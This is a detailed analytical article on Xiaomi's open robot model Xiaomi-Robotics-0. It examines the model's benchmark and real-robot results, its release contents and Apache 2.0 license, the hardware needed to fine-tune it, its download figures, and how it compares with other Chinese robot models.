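| MMMU | Expert knowledge in many subjects | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| TextVQA | Text in photographs | 72.0 | 78.0 |
| ScienceQA | Science questions | 79.4 | 92.7 |
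| ChartQA | Charts | 59.2 | 76.8 |

Cai and colleagues write that the model "matches" its base on several of these tests. That is fair for ERQA, SEED and POPE, but the base scores higher on nine of the ten and averages 76.5 against 71.0. On ChartQA, the new model answers about 440 fewer of the 2,500 questions correctly, far more than chance could explain. A more accurate summary is that it keeps most of its general abilities but loses a substantial part of its skill with charts and science questions.

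Some of the loss may come from how the model formats its answers. Cai and colleagues show examples where it wrote a number as a word when the question called for digits, and a scoring program can mark such answers wrong. They also show real mistakes in calculations from crowded charts.

Only the small gain on ERQA would suggest that robot training improved the VLM's understanding. Cai and colleagues suspect that the image-and-text examples made from robot recordings helped. But ERQA has only 400 questions, so the gain is three extra correct answers, or less than one point, and the standard error is about 3.5 points. EO-1, a smaller model, scores 45.5.

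The image-and-text data clearly mattered, because a version that Xiaomi pre-trained without it scored 0.0 on all ten tests. Random guessing would get about half of POPE's yes-or-no questions right, so the model had apparently stopped producing usable answers. It may still have recognized some of the objects, but the test couldn't detect that.

The comparison with other robot models has the same problem. π0.5 scored zero on four tests, including POPE, probably because the version its developers released can't answer in the required form either. MolmoAct is a more useful comparison because it can answer questions. Xiaomi's model scored higher than MolmoAct on nine of the ten tests, often by a wide margin, but lost on ScienceQA, 79.4 to 91.1.

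### Harder tests by outsiders

RoboTwin 2.0 is a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, so it is closer to Xiaomi's own setup than LIBERO. *MiniWAM* (2026), which uses Xiaomi-Robotics-0 as a baseline, cites the benchmark developers' figure of a 40.5% success rate for the model. Two other models in the comparison, AHA-WAM and StarVLA-OFT, scored 33.8% and 24.8%. Training data matters a great deal here, since AHA-WAM scored 33.8% when trained only on tidy scenes but 92.8% when also trained on randomized ones.

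Newer benchmarks are designed to cover a wider range of skills. RoboCasa365 simulates 365 everyday tasks in many different kitchens. RoboDojo combines 42 simulated tasks with 18 on real robots (Chen, Chen and colleagues, *RoboDojo*, 2026). Academic groups run its official evaluations without company funding.

RoboDojo's simulated tasks fall into five groups. Generalization tasks change the objects, lighting, background and clutter. Precision tasks include inserting tubes into narrow holes. Long-horizon tasks have many steps, such as sorting several objects. Memory tasks require the robot to remember something it can no longer see, and open tasks combine familiar skills in ways that are absent from the training data. Chen and colleagues trained 30 models on about 21 hours of demonstrations and compared them with experts who operated the simulated robot by remote control:

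| Group | Xiaomi, success | Best model, success | Human experts, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 5.6% | 9.3% | 87.8% |
| Precision | 4.6% | 12.0% | 64.0% |
| Long-horizon | 6.9% | 14.9% | 74.3% |
| Memory | 3.7% | 12.1% | 74.3% |
| Open | 0.2% | 1.7% | 79.8% |
| Average | 4.2% | 8.8% | 76.0% |

When Chen and colleagues froze the rankings for their paper on 3 July 2026, Xiaomi's model was fifth of the 30 by success rate and sixth by a score that gives credit for partly finished tasks. It ranked ahead of π0 and Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7. The same model family completes about 4% of the tasks on this benchmark and nearly 99% on LIBERO, which shows how easy LIBERO has become.

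The generalization results suggest the same weakness as LIBERO-Plus. When Chen and colleagues randomized the scenes, the partial-credit score of Xiaomi's model fell 92%, from 13.8 to 1.1, while π0.5's fell 72%, from 20.9 to 5.8. Nearly all the models lost most of their score, but Xiaomi's lost a larger share than π0.5 both here and on LIBERO-Plus.

For the real-robot tasks, Chen and colleagues used three types of two-armed robot and gave each model ten attempts per task. Three people scored the attempts without knowing which model controlled the robot. Xiaomi's model succeeded in 7 of 180 attempts (3.9%) and came fourth of ten models by both success rate and partial credit. The leader, π0.5, succeeded in 23, and human operators succeeded every time.

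Xiaomi's seven successes were in covering blocks, putting things in a safe, inserting tubes and stacking bowls. Its model never succeeded on one of the three robots. Chen and colleagues trained each model only once per robot, with 100 demonstrations per task, and Xiaomi's own engineers might have got better results from their model. The difference between Xiaomi's 7 successes and the third-placed model's 8 is meaningless, but the gap to π0.5 is too large to dismiss.

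One of the 18 tasks was taking Lego apart, for which Xiaomi had collected 338 hours of demonstrations on its own robot. On RoboDojo's robot, which has different arms, and with far fewer demonstrations, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 failed all ten attempts, while π0.5 succeeded once.

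## How well did it do on real robots?

Xiaomi's own tests went much better than RoboDojo's. They used the same two-armed, three-camera robot on which the company had recorded its training data. The robot had to take Lego structures apart and sort the bricks by color, or fold towels. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* compares four systems on both tasks:

| System | Moves while the model computes | Trained with Xiaomi's remedies against copying |
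|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | No | No |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0, synchronous | No | No |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 with the December version of real-time chunking (RTC) | Yes | No |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0, full version | Yes | Yes |

Both synchronous systems pause between chunks, so comparing them mainly compares the models. Comparing the RTC variant with the full version tests the remedies, such as the Λ-shape mask.

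Xiaomi adapted π0.5 with Physical Intelligence's official procedure and the same training settings as its own model. The comparison still favored Xiaomi's model in two ways. Its pre-training had already included the Lego and towel recordings, whereas π0.5 was trained on them only in the final phase. Xiaomi also ran π0.5 with pauses, although the original RTC works on existing models without retraining. The full version's lead over π0.5 therefore reflects both a different model and a different way of running it.

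### Taking Lego apart

The Lego structures had 5, 10 or 20 bricks. Xiaomi built three different structures of each size and gave every system three attempts at each. A further test, also with three attempts, used 34 bricks, some loose and some joined in twos and threes. That makes 30 attempts and 417 bricks per system.

The success rate is the share of bricks that end up in the right bin, and throughput is the number of correctly sorted bricks divided by the total time. The success rate is a lenient measure for the larger structures. A robot that sorted 95% of the bricks correctly would fail to sort one brick per 20-brick structure on average. If its errors were independent, it would sort every brick correctly in only about 36% of those structures.

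All four systems had similar success rates, though the two synchronous ones did slightly better than the two asynchronous ones. The full version had the highest throughput, and its lead over the RTC variant suggests that the remedies helped. The synchronous version of Xiaomi's model also had higher throughput than π0.5, so part of Xiaomi's advantage on this task did not come from removing the pauses.

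The small differences in accuracy could come from very few bricks. The nine attempts with five-brick structures involve only 45 bricks, so each brick accounts for 2.2 percentage points. But Cai and colleagues give a physical explanation that makes the difference more believable. The asynchronous robots reacted less readily and gripped less precisely. Tension then built up between the bricks and the gripper's fingers, and some bricks shot out of the workspace.

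### The price of moving without pauses

When an asynchronous robot switches to a new chunk of actions, the images used to compute that chunk are about a tenth of a second old and don't show whether a brick has since twisted in the grip. A synchronous robot stands still while it waits for its next chunk, so the scene has usually not changed. The difference matters more when two grippers are pulling on the same small object than when one arm is moving through empty air.

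Even with Xiaomi's remedies, the full version sorted slightly fewer bricks correctly than the synchronous one. The remedies apparently reduce the drawbacks of asynchronous execution without removing them.

A robot can lose more bricks and still have a higher throughput, because throughput is the number of bricks it handles per minute multiplied by its success rate. In a made-up example, a robot that handles 10 bricks a minute and sorts 99% of them correctly has a throughput of 9.9. A second robot that handles 12 a minute and sorts 95% correctly has a throughput of 11.4, which is 15% higher, but it loses six bricks every ten minutes while the first loses one.

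Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what happens when the robot loses an object. Somebody can pick a Lego brick up off the floor, but in a factory, a part that flies out of the gripper might stop the line, and the few extra parts per minute wouldn't make up for the delay.

### Folding towels

In the towel test, each system folded towels for two uninterrupted runs of 30 minutes, using six different towels. An attempt that took more than two minutes counted as a failure. The full version folded 1.2 towels a minute, while the other three systems each folded about one. Over the hour, that is roughly 72 towels against 60.

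The RTC variant was no faster than the synchronous version, even though it never had to stop and wait for the model. Cai and colleagues trace this to how it handled towels that wouldn't open. To flatten a towel, the robot holds it up and flings it open. When the grippers had accidentally caught several layers of cloth, flinging couldn't open the towel, and the robot needed to put it down and grip it again. The RTC variant often kept flinging it instead.

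A few of these loops would be enough to cancel the time the variant saved. Suppose it folds a towel in 50 seconds when nothing goes wrong, the same as the full version's average. If it got stuck on five towels an hour, for two minutes each, it would have 50 minutes left to fold 60 towels, which is about what Xiaomi measured. The actual number of stuck towels may have been different, since the two versions may also have differed in speed when things went well.

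The full version avoided the loops, so the time it saved by not pausing could account for most of its lead over the synchronous version. If the synchronous robot executed 15 steps between pauses, as in the earlier example, it was idle about 14% of the time, and removing the pauses would raise its rate from 1 towel a minute to 1.16. If it executed all 30 steps of each chunk before pausing, the rate would rise only to 1.08, and the rest of the gain would have to come from something else, such as fewer failed folds.

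### How solid is the 20% gain?

A difference of 12 towels in an hour is probably more than luck, but this depends on how much the folding times varied. If their standard deviation was 30% of the average, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.4 towels, and a gap of 12 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. If it was as large as the average, which the two-minute limit makes unlikely, the standard error would be about 11.5 towels, and a gap of 12 could easily arise by chance.

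The gain itself is more certain than its size. If Xiaomi rounded both rates to one decimal place, the real gap could be anywhere from 6 to 18 towels. Xiaomi's own staff ran the tests, and their report doesn't mention the kind of blind scoring RoboDojo used. Still, counting folded towels leaves less room for judgment than giving partial credit for an unfinished task.

Throughput also doesn't show how often a robot fails. A robot that needed 40 seconds per towel could fold 72 in 48 minutes and spend the other 12 minutes of the hour on six failed attempts. It would have the same throughput as a slower robot that never failed. Xiaomi's abstract mentions high success rates on both tasks, but for towels it reports throughput.

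The result is useful evidence about speed, much stronger than a short video of one perfect fold would have been. A 4.7-billion-parameter model, running on a consumer graphics card, controlled two arms for half an hour at a stretch and folded soft, unpredictable objects at a steady pace. It was faster than the same model running with pauses.

### Hundreds of hours of practice

The Lego and towel-folding tasks both had far more training data than most laboratories could collect. At one towel a minute, Xiaomi's 400 hours of towel recordings would show about 24,000 towels being folded. If post-training used all the recordings, it went through the Lego data about twice and the towel data nearly four times, on top of pre-training.

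The tests used different Lego structures and towels but did not move the robot to a new home or workplace, and Cai and colleagues do not describe any of the bricks or towels as new to the model. The results therefore show how well the model performs a task it has practiced at length, but give little evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

Stuff made a similar point in February, joking that readers should hope their robot project needed to fold towels or take Lego apart. It added that both tasks require a lot of dexterity and that the skills should transfer "eventually".

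Xiaomi offered some evidence that the model could adapt to a new task in April, when it released its post-training code. It trained the model on 20 hours of recordings of earbuds being put into their charging case. The robot has to pick up each small earbud, match it to the left or right slot, and line it up precisely. According to the release page for *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, the robot inserted three sets in a row without a failure.

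Twenty hours is one-twentieth of the towel data, so this result is encouraging, especially for a task where small errors can cause failure. But three successes are too few to show that the robot is reliable. A robot that packed 80% of sets correctly would succeed three times in a row about half the time, and one that packed 50% would do so one time in eight. Xiaomi also didn't test a rival model on the earbuds, so the demonstration doesn't show whether its model needed less data than π0.5 would have.

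The same page has videos of the robot taking apart a 20-brick structure and changing its grip after a failed grasp. The videos show that the model can recover from some mistakes, but not how often it does.

Results on other new tasks were mixed. In July, Xiaomi tested the February model against its successor, giving it ten attempts at each of four jobs. After training on at most about ten hours of recordings per job, the February model never loaded laundry into a washing machine and refilled a printer with paper at most twice. It did better at packing a box, and succeeded every time after training on more recordings. Twenty hours of recordings may have been enough for the earbud task, but the amount needed clearly varies a lot between tasks.

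### Has anyone repeated the tests?

As of December 2026, no outside group seems to have repeated the Lego or towel tests on Xiaomi's type of robot. The closest outside test is RoboDojo's Lego task, which Xiaomi's model never completed. The model also earned almost no partial credit, scoring 0.7 out of 100 compared with 14.8 for π0.5.

That failure doesn't contradict Xiaomi's results, because the conditions were so different. Chen and colleagues provided about 18 hours of recordings for 18 real-robot tasks. That is roughly an hour per task, a tiny fraction of what Xiaomi had for Lego. Nine of the ten models they tested failed every Lego attempt. Human operators using the same arms succeeded every time, so the hardware was good enough. Most likely, an hour of recordings is far too little for this task, and the Lego skills from Xiaomi's pre-training did not carry over to another robot.

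Outside researchers have measured the model's speed, but only in simulation. Wang and colleagues found that the LIBERO version of Xiaomi's model averaged 25 milliseconds per run, compared with 59 for π0.5. Xiaomi's model also used less graphics memory, about 10 gigabytes compared with 14. The 25 milliseconds can't be compared directly with Xiaomi's own figure of 80, because the LIBERO version predicts 10 steps at a time instead of 30 and the hardware may have differed.

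Wang and colleagues did not control for hardware or software settings across the models either, so the gap between 25 and 59 milliseconds is only a rough comparison. But it is consistent with the Lego test, where the synchronous version of Xiaomi's model had higher throughput than π0.5 at a similar success rate. A shorter computing time would mean shorter pauses, which could explain at least part of the difference in throughput.

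## What exactly did Xiaomi make open, and who has used it?

Xiaomi published the weights of Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which let outside researchers test it. But the downloads don't seem to include the versions that took Lego apart and folded towels, so nobody outside the company can rerun those two tests with the same model.

The February release consisted of the technical report, the weights, and the code for running the model. Gasgoo reported that the material was on GitHub, where developers share code, and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. On 1 May 2026, Xiaomi's Hugging Face page listed six checkpoints, or saved copies of a model's weights. One is the pre-trained model, the starting point for adapting it to a robot. The other five are for the simulated tests, with one for LIBERO, two for CALVIN and two for SimplerEnv.

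Cai and colleagues released the "pre-trained and post-trained checkpoints" promised in *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, but every post-trained checkpoint listed controls a simulated robot. Simulators normally wait for the model, so these checkpoints probably don't use the training for asynchronous execution, the most original part of the work.

Xiaomi closed much of this gap on 27 April, when it released what it calls the full pipeline for post-training. According to a summary of the company's April post on *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, which describes post-training as the "last mile" in getting these models to work on real robots, the release includes software for processing recordings, training scripts and code for running the trained model. Before the release, a laboratory with the pre-trained weights had to write its own training program from the technical report, which leaves out some necessary details,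 such as the width of the window in the Λ-shape attention mask.

| Part | Availability |
|---|---|
| Technical report | Public since February |
| Pre-trained weights | Public since February |
| Weights for the simulated tests | Public since February |
| Code for running the model | Public since February |
| Post-training code and data processing | Public since 27 April |
| Weights for Lego, towels and earbuds | Not on Xiaomi's list on 1 May |
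| Xiaomi's own robot recordings | Not on Xiaomi's list on 1 May |
| Pre-training code | Not in either announced release |

### Could somebody else rebuild it?

Xiaomi's Hugging Face page listed no datasets on 1 May. The missing data included the 738 hours of Lego and towel recordings, which make up roughly two-fifths of the robot data in pre-training, and the 20 hours of earbud recordings behind the April demonstration.

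Much of the remaining data is available from other developers, including general image-and-text collections such as Cambrian-1 and FineVision. But anyone who repeated Xiaomi's automatic labelling would get a similar but not identical dataset.

The missing recordings are a smaller obstacle than they may seem. One operator recording for 40 hours a week would need a little over 18 weeks to produce 738 hours, so a team of four could do it in about five weeks, plus the time for setting up scenes and discarding bad attempts. The computing power is harder to come by. Cai and colleagues report 40,000 pre-training steps with 32,768 examples each:

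40,000 × 32,768 ≈ 1.3 billion examples

That is 16 times as many as in the post-training for Lego and eight times as many as for towels.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It requires the complete training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 does not meet at least the training code requirement, so "open weights with open post-training code" would describe it more accurately than Xiaomi's "open source".

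For many purposes the difference doesn't matter. With the weights, anyone can run the model, adapt it and look for its weaknesses. They can also test how much the robot pre-training helped, which the technical report leaves open. A laboratory could post-train Xiaomi's pre-trained model on some task, do the same with plain Qwen3-VL paired with a new diffusion transformer, and compare the results. It can't test how removing the Lego recordings from pre-training would affect the Lego results, because that would require training the whole model again.

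### What the license allows

The software company Mixpeek tags the pre-trained weights as Apache 2.0 in its model catalog entry, *Xiaomi-Robotics-0-Pretrain*. This standard open-source license allows anyone to use, change and sell the licensed work without paying or asking permission.

For instance, a company could train the model to fold hotel towels, sell the robot, and keep the new weights and its own recordings secret. If it passes on the model itself, it must include a copy of the license, keep the existing copyright notices and mark the files it has changed. The license doesn't give it the right to use Xiaomi's name as a brand.

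The license also grants users any of Xiaomi's patent rights that they need to use the model as released. A user who sues over patents in the model loses that grant. For a business, the patent grant can matter as much as the copyright permission, because a technique such as the Λ-shape mask could in principle be patented even though the code is public.

Xiaomi can't withdraw the license from people who follow its terms. It could release later models on stricter conditions, but the February weights would remain free to use. The license provides no warranty and, as far as the law allows, excludes Xiaomi's liability for damage, such as when the model drives a robot arm into a cabinet.

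### What a small laboratory would need

Running the model takes relatively little hardware. At two bytes per parameter, its 4.7 billion parameters take up 9.4 gigabytes, which fits easily in the 24 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 4090. With that card and the released checkpoints, a student could rerun the LIBERO test without owning a robot.

A real robot needs more preparation. Xiaomi's software puts all the sensor readings on a common clock. Thirty times a second, it combines the camera image and joint reading closest to that moment into one input. Without this step, the model might get an image of the gripper and a joint reading from slightly later, which would not match the examples it learned from.

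The demonstrations come next. The earbud task, a demanding one, used 20 hours of recordings, which gives a rough idea of the amount involved. The gap between earbud and slot is less than a millimeter, and the case is so smooth that things shift on contact, so the robot has to correct its aim as it moves.

Fine-tuning is where a single RTX 4090 stops being enough. Training needs memory for the weights and also for the gradients (the direction in which to change each weight) and for the optimizer, which keeps a more precise copy of every weight and two running averages. In a common setup this adds up to 16 bytes per parameter, so the model would need

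4.7 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 75 gigabytes

and the intermediate results for each training example come on top of that.

Xiaomi spread the work over several cards with a method called ZeRO-2. Every card holds all the weights, at two bytes per parameter, but the cards share the other 14 bytes between them. With n cards, each one needs

4.7 × (2 + 14/n) gigabytes

Across eight cards, that is 17.6 gigabytes each, again not counting the intermediate results. Small batches might just fit on eight consumer cards, but data-center cards with 80 gigabytes would leave far more room.

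Freezing the vision-language model and training only the diffusion transformer would take less memory. The frozen part would take up about 9 gigabytes and the part being trained about 5, so this could fit on one RTX 4090. The robot would then depend on what the vision-language model had already learned to represent, and Cai and colleagues don't report how well that works for a new task.

Xiaomi's own post-training used far more computing power than most laboratories have. Individual developers have adapted similar models on a much smaller scale:

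| Training run | Examples per step | Steps | Total examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0, towels | 2,048 | 80,000 | 164 million |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0, Lego | 2,048 | 40,000 | 82 million |
| π0.5, one user's LIBERO version | 56 | 100,000 | 5.6 million |

The π0.5 run comes from *pi05 fm libero*, a model that a Hugging Face user published after retraining all of its parameters. In *evo1 libero*, zuoxingdong reports training a smaller robot model, EVO1, on two H100 data-center cards with 64 examples on each. At 64 examples per card, Xiaomi's batch would need 32 such cards, or the same two cards processing 16 small batches before each update.

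Both runs were for simulated tasks, which are easier than folding a towel. But a laboratory with less data also needs less training. Twenty hours of recordings contain about 2.2 million timesteps. Going through them four times, about as often as Xiaomi went through its towel data, would take 8.6 million examples, one-nineteenth as many as the towel run. A run of that size is realistic for a university group with a few data-center cards, but out of reach for most people whose only card is an RTX 4090, the one Xiaomi used in its tests.

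### Xiaomi's stated reasons

Cai and colleagues say they released the code and weights "to facilitate future research." The April release serves that aim better than the February one because it includes the training code, which researchers need if they want to improve a training method.

Xiaomi was also recruiting. GMT8 Press's summary of Lei Jun's announcement gives the test results, then an invitation to join the robotics team. On its robotics website, below the list of releases, Xiaomi says it wants to build general-purpose robots and is looking for people who combine academic vision with "engineering firepower". A public model is a reasonable way to reach them, since engineers can read the code before applying.

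Neither reason requires giving away the recordings, and Xiaomi does not appear to have explained why it kept them.

### How many people use it?

Interest was modest in the first months. Hugging Face counts a model's downloads over roughly the past month, and on 1 May the figures for Xiaomi's six checkpoints were:

| Checkpoint | Downloads | Likes |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 668 | 5 |
| LIBERO | 547 | 8 |
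| SimplerEnv, WidowX | 74 | 1 |
| CALVIN, new environment | 52 | 1 |
| CALVIN, familiar environment | 44 | 3 |
| SimplerEnv, Google robot | 18 | 1 |

That makes 1,403 downloads and 19 likes. The number of people who downloaded the model is probably smaller, because a server that fetches it again for every test can be counted many times. The LIBERO version was almost as popular as the pre-trained one, which suggests that many users wanted to check or compare benchmark scores rather than adapt the model to a robot.

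Download counts for other robot models were of a similar order. LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics software library, offers a LIBERO version of π0, and LeRobot's *π₀ (Pi0)* page showed 575 downloads in a month in a copy saved in August 2026. LeRobot's *X-VLA* page, for a smaller model with 0.9 billion parameters, showed 2,547. The counts cover different months, and Physical Intelligence also distributes π0 through its own channels, so the comparison shows only that 547 downloads was ordinary for a benchmark version of a robot model.

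Few downloads lead to a new public model. The same π0 page listed only two fine-tuned versions. Companies that adapt a model for their own robots have no reason to publish the result, so their use wouldn't show up there.

In an April post, Xiaomi ranked the model sixth in the world among VLA models by Hugging Face downloads. The summary of the post doesn't give the download count or the period it covers. The claim may well be true, since downloads usually peak just after a release, but with monthly totals this low, a model can rank high with few users.

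The clearest evidence of use is in research. Wang and colleagues and the RoboDojo team both tested the model as one of several in a comparison, but neither built a new model on it. Their work shows the value of open weights, because they found weaknesses that were not apparent from Xiaomi's own report.

### A service built on the model

At least one small business says it has built a product on the model. NWO Robotics offers an online service that lets customers send a robot commands such as "pick up the box". In *NWO Robotics API*, a post on a forum for robot developers, Pater describes it as a production platform from PUBLICAE, a former student firm at a university incubator. The service routes object-handling tasks to Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and text-reading tasks to a DeepSeek model.

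The post includes no test data to support its large claims. It promises responses in under 50 milliseconds from anywhere in the world, while Xiaomi needed 80 milliseconds for the computation alone, with the graphics card next to the robot. A faster card could make up some of the difference, but the network adds its own delay.

Pater also writes that robots can learn new tasks from three to five demonstrations. Xiaomi's model had 100 demonstrations per task on RoboDojo's real robots and still succeeded in only about 4% of attempts. The service may be useful for simple jobs, but Pater names no customers and doesn't explain how one model could control robots it was never trained on.

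Mixpeek also offers to run Xiaomi's model for customers, but its description of the service covers storing outputs in a searchable database and doesn't mention controlling a robot. The description reads like boilerplate for every model in Mixpeek's catalog, so it isn't evidence that anyone uses the service.

Xiaomi opened the February model's successor, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, on 5 August, TechNode reported, so newcomers since then have had less reason to choose the older model. Xiaomi itself uses the newer model in its household trial in an apartment building for young employees, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *小米机器人“双线突破”* (2026).

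## How does it compare with other open robot models from China?

Xiaomi-Robotics-0 was at least the fifth open robot model that a Chinese company released within about a month. The startup Spirit AI announced Spirit v1.5 on 12 January 2026 in *RoboChallenge's Top-Ranked Embodied AI Model Goes Open Source*. Robbyant, a robotics company owned by the payments company Ant Group, released LingBot-VLA late in January. Unitree, which makes humanoid and four-legged robots, released UnifoLM-VLA-0 on 29 January (Unitree, 2026). Alibaba's research arm, the DAMO Academy, released RynnBrain on 10 February, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba Unveils Robot ‘Brain,’ Raising Stakes in Embodied AI Race* (2026). Xiaomi released its model two days later.

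Two other Chinese companies had published models in September 2025. The startup X Square Robot released WALL-OSS, and the robot maker AgiBot open-sourced GO-1, which it had developed with two research institutes in Shanghai.

| Model and maker | Opened | Parameters | Base model | Training data | License | What was released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS, X Square Robot | September 2025 | 4 billion | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Over 10,000 hours, including question-and-answer data | Unconfirmed | Weights, training code |
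| GO-1, AgiBot | September 2025 | 3 billion | InternVL2.5-2B | Over 1 million recordings from one type of robot | Non-commercial | Weights, code, robot data |
| Spirit v1.5, Spirit AI | January 2026 | Over 4 billion | Qwen3-VL-4B | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Weights, code for running it |
| LingBot-VLA, Robbyant | January 2026 | About 4 billion | Qwen2.5-VL | 20,000 hours from nine types of robot | Unconfirmed | Weights, training code, test data |
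| UnifoLM-VLA-0, Unitree | January 2026 | About 8 billion | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 340 hours from open robot datasets | Non-commercial | Weights, training code |
| RynnBrain, Alibaba | February 2026 | 2, 8 and 30 billion | Qwen3-VL | 20 million image, video and text examples | Unconfirmed | Seven sets of weights, code |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0, Xiaomi | February 2026 | 4.7 billion | Qwen3-VL-4B | 200 million timesteps, roughly 1,850 hours | Apache 2.0 | Weights, code for running it, post-training code in April |

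Xiaomi's license is more permissive than AgiBot's or Unitree's. AgiBot-World's *GO-1* and Unitree's *UnifoLM-VLA-0* (2026) both have a Creative Commons license that allows research and adaptation but not commercial use, and anyone who shares a modified version must do so under the same terms. A startup could sell a robot that runs Xiaomi's model, but it would need separate permission to sell one that runs either of the others. However, AgiBot published its recordings, which cover 217 tasks according to *AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025), while Xiaomi did not release its Lego and towel recordings.

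### A common design

Six of the seven models start from an Alibaba Qwen model. Spirit v1.5 is the most similar to Xiaomi's. Spirit AI combined the same version of Qwen3-VL with a diffusion transformer and released the model a month earlier.

Xiaomi's order of training was not new either. *Igniting VLMs toward the Embodied Space* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how X Square Robot first taught WALL-OSS's vision-language model to predict movements as tokens. It then froze that model while training the flow-matching part, and finally trained both together. Xiaomi's vision-language model predicts several candidate movements instead of tokens, but the stages are otherwise much the same. Xiaomi's most distinctive contribution is therefore the smooth joining of action chunks.

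LIBERO, the benchmark that Xiaomi's announcement relied on, does little to separate these models. The project page for Unitree's *UnifoLM-VLA-0* gives an average of 98.7%, the same as Xiaomi's. With the usual 500 attempts in each of the four suites, Unitree's scores correspond to 1,973 successes and Xiaomi's to 1,974. Unitree pre-trained on about 340 hours of robot recordings, less than a fifth of Xiaomi's total, so a high LIBERO score evidently doesn't require much robot data.

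Spirit v1.5 has a stronger kind of evidence because it was tested on RoboChallenge, which runs models on real robots. EHangzhou's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 50.33% of attempts across 30 tasks and took first place from π0.5. Like Xiaomi, Spirit AI did not publish everything at once. The January release contained the base model, one version adapted to a task, and the code for running them. In *Spirit-v1.5* (2026), Spirit AI promised the fine-tuning code for later in the quarter.

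### RynnBrain plans, and other software moves the robot

The table includes RynnBrain because it appeared in the same week and its makers describe it as a robot's brain, but the released versions don't control motors. RynnBrain answers with text and with points, boxes or paths in an image (Dang, Guo and colleagues, *RynnBrain*, 2026). In this respect it resembles Xiaomi's MiMo-Embodied.

RynnBrain writes each position as a pair of whole numbers between 0 and 1,000, whatever the size of the picture. If it places the handle of a mug at (500, 250) in an image of 1,280 by 720 pixels, the handle is at

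(500/1,000 × 1,280, 250/1,000 × 720) = (640, 180)

Another program still has to work out how far away the handle is and move the gripper there, a step that Xiaomi-Robotics-0 doesn't need.

Planning this way means the same plan can serve different robots, and a person can see which mug the model has chosen before anything moves. RynnBrain also takes video as input, so it can point out an object that appeared earlier but is no longer in view. Xiaomi's February model uses only the current images.

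Dang and colleagues built a version that outputs movements, RynnBrain-VLA, and report that it beat adapted versions of π0.5 at grasping in complicated scenes. They also write that all their model weights are public, but the release list on Alibaba DAMO Academy's project page doesn't include RynnBrain-VLA. It includes the three general models and the specialized versions for planning, navigation and spatial reasoning. These released models do a different job from Xiaomi's, so comparing their benchmark scores would make little sense.

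### LingBot-VLA, the closest rival

LingBot-VLA does the same job as Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and has a similar size and structure. It joins a Qwen model to an action network that uses flow matching, and it predicts 50 steps at a time, while Xiaomi's model predicts 30.

The main difference is the training data. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu et al., 2026) describes about 20,000 hours of teleoperation, more than ten times Xiaomi's estimated total, on nine types of two-armed robot. Some of the robots are humanoids and others are arms on a wheeled base.

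The team also trained versions of its model on different amounts of data, from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, and tested them on 25 real tasks. Success rose steadily with more data and showed no sign of levelling off at 20,000 hours. Xiaomi published no comparable test of its February model, so there is no way to tell how much that model would have gained from more data.

#### The GM-100 tasks

Robbyant tested LingBot-VLA on GM-100 (Great March 100), a set of 100 tasks for real robots. Wang, Liu and colleagues designed it because most robot datasets and tests repeat a few common actions, especially picking up and holding objects (*The Great March 100*, 2026). GM-100 includes scooping rice, squeezing ketchup onto a plate, packing eggs and replacing a paper roll.

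To choose the tasks, the team collected those in earlier robot research and removed duplicates. It then used a Qwen language model to propose new combinations of actions and objects, including rare ones, and to rate whether a robot could perform them. Five human experts made the final selection based on the physical skills involved, ignoring practical usefulness, so a high score would not necessarily mean a robot was ready for work.

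For each task, operators recorded 130 demonstrations. The original study used 100 of these for training and the starting arrangements from the other 30 as test cases, so that different models could be tested in the same situations. On the first ten tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 24.9% of attempts and the older π0 in 4.4%. This clear gap makes the test more informative than LIBERO, where both models score above 94%.

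Robbyant trained on all 130 demonstrations and gave each model 15 attempts per task on each robot, with a limit of three minutes. All the models ran on the same machines in random order. These are the averages over four types of robot:

| Model | Tasks completed | Steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| GR00T N1.6 (Nvidia) | 7.3% | 16.7% |
| π0.5 | 13.0% | 27.3% |
| LingBot-VLA without depth training | 16.2% | 34.3% |
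| LingBot-VLA with depth training | 16.9% | 35.2% |

The best model still fails about five times in six. It leads π0.5 by 3.9 percentage points, a gap too large to be luck in individual attempts, since each model made at least 4,500. The choice of tasks affects the comparison more. On one of the robots, LingBot-VLA completed task 46 in 73% of attempts and π0.5 in 13%, but on task 60 LingBot-VLA succeeded in 13% and π0.5 in 93%. Someone with a particular job in mind would have to test both models.

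The depth training, which teaches the model to estimate how far away things are, has weaker support. It added only 0.7 points on average and lowered the success rate on two of the four robots.

Robbyant was also not a neutral tester, because Kecheng Zheng, who led the LingBot-VLA project, helped design GM-100. But the tasks and recordings are public, so a rival can repeat the test. The GM-100 website accepts results from anyone, and its team labels them "checked" after verifying them with the model's weights.

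### Many robots or fast movement?

Robbyant wanted a model that users could adapt cheaply to many robots and tasks, while Xiaomi wanted one that keeps the robot moving while it computes. Their tests reflect these goals. GM-100, which Robbyant used, counts a task as completed whether it takes 30 seconds or 150, so removing an 80-millisecond pause would hardly change the score. Xiaomi's towel test measured towels per minute on one type of robot, so the ability to control eight other types would not have improved a model's result.

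When Wu, Lu and colleagues write about speed, they mostly mean the speed of training. Their software processes 261 examples a second on eight graphics cards, which they say is 1.5 to 2.8 times the speed of other robot-training software. At that rate, a run as long as Xiaomi's towel training would take about a week. A smaller run of 8.6 million examples, which 20 hours of recordings might need, would take nine hours. Xiaomi's model could be slower to train, but the figures give an idea of how much time a laboratory can save with better software.

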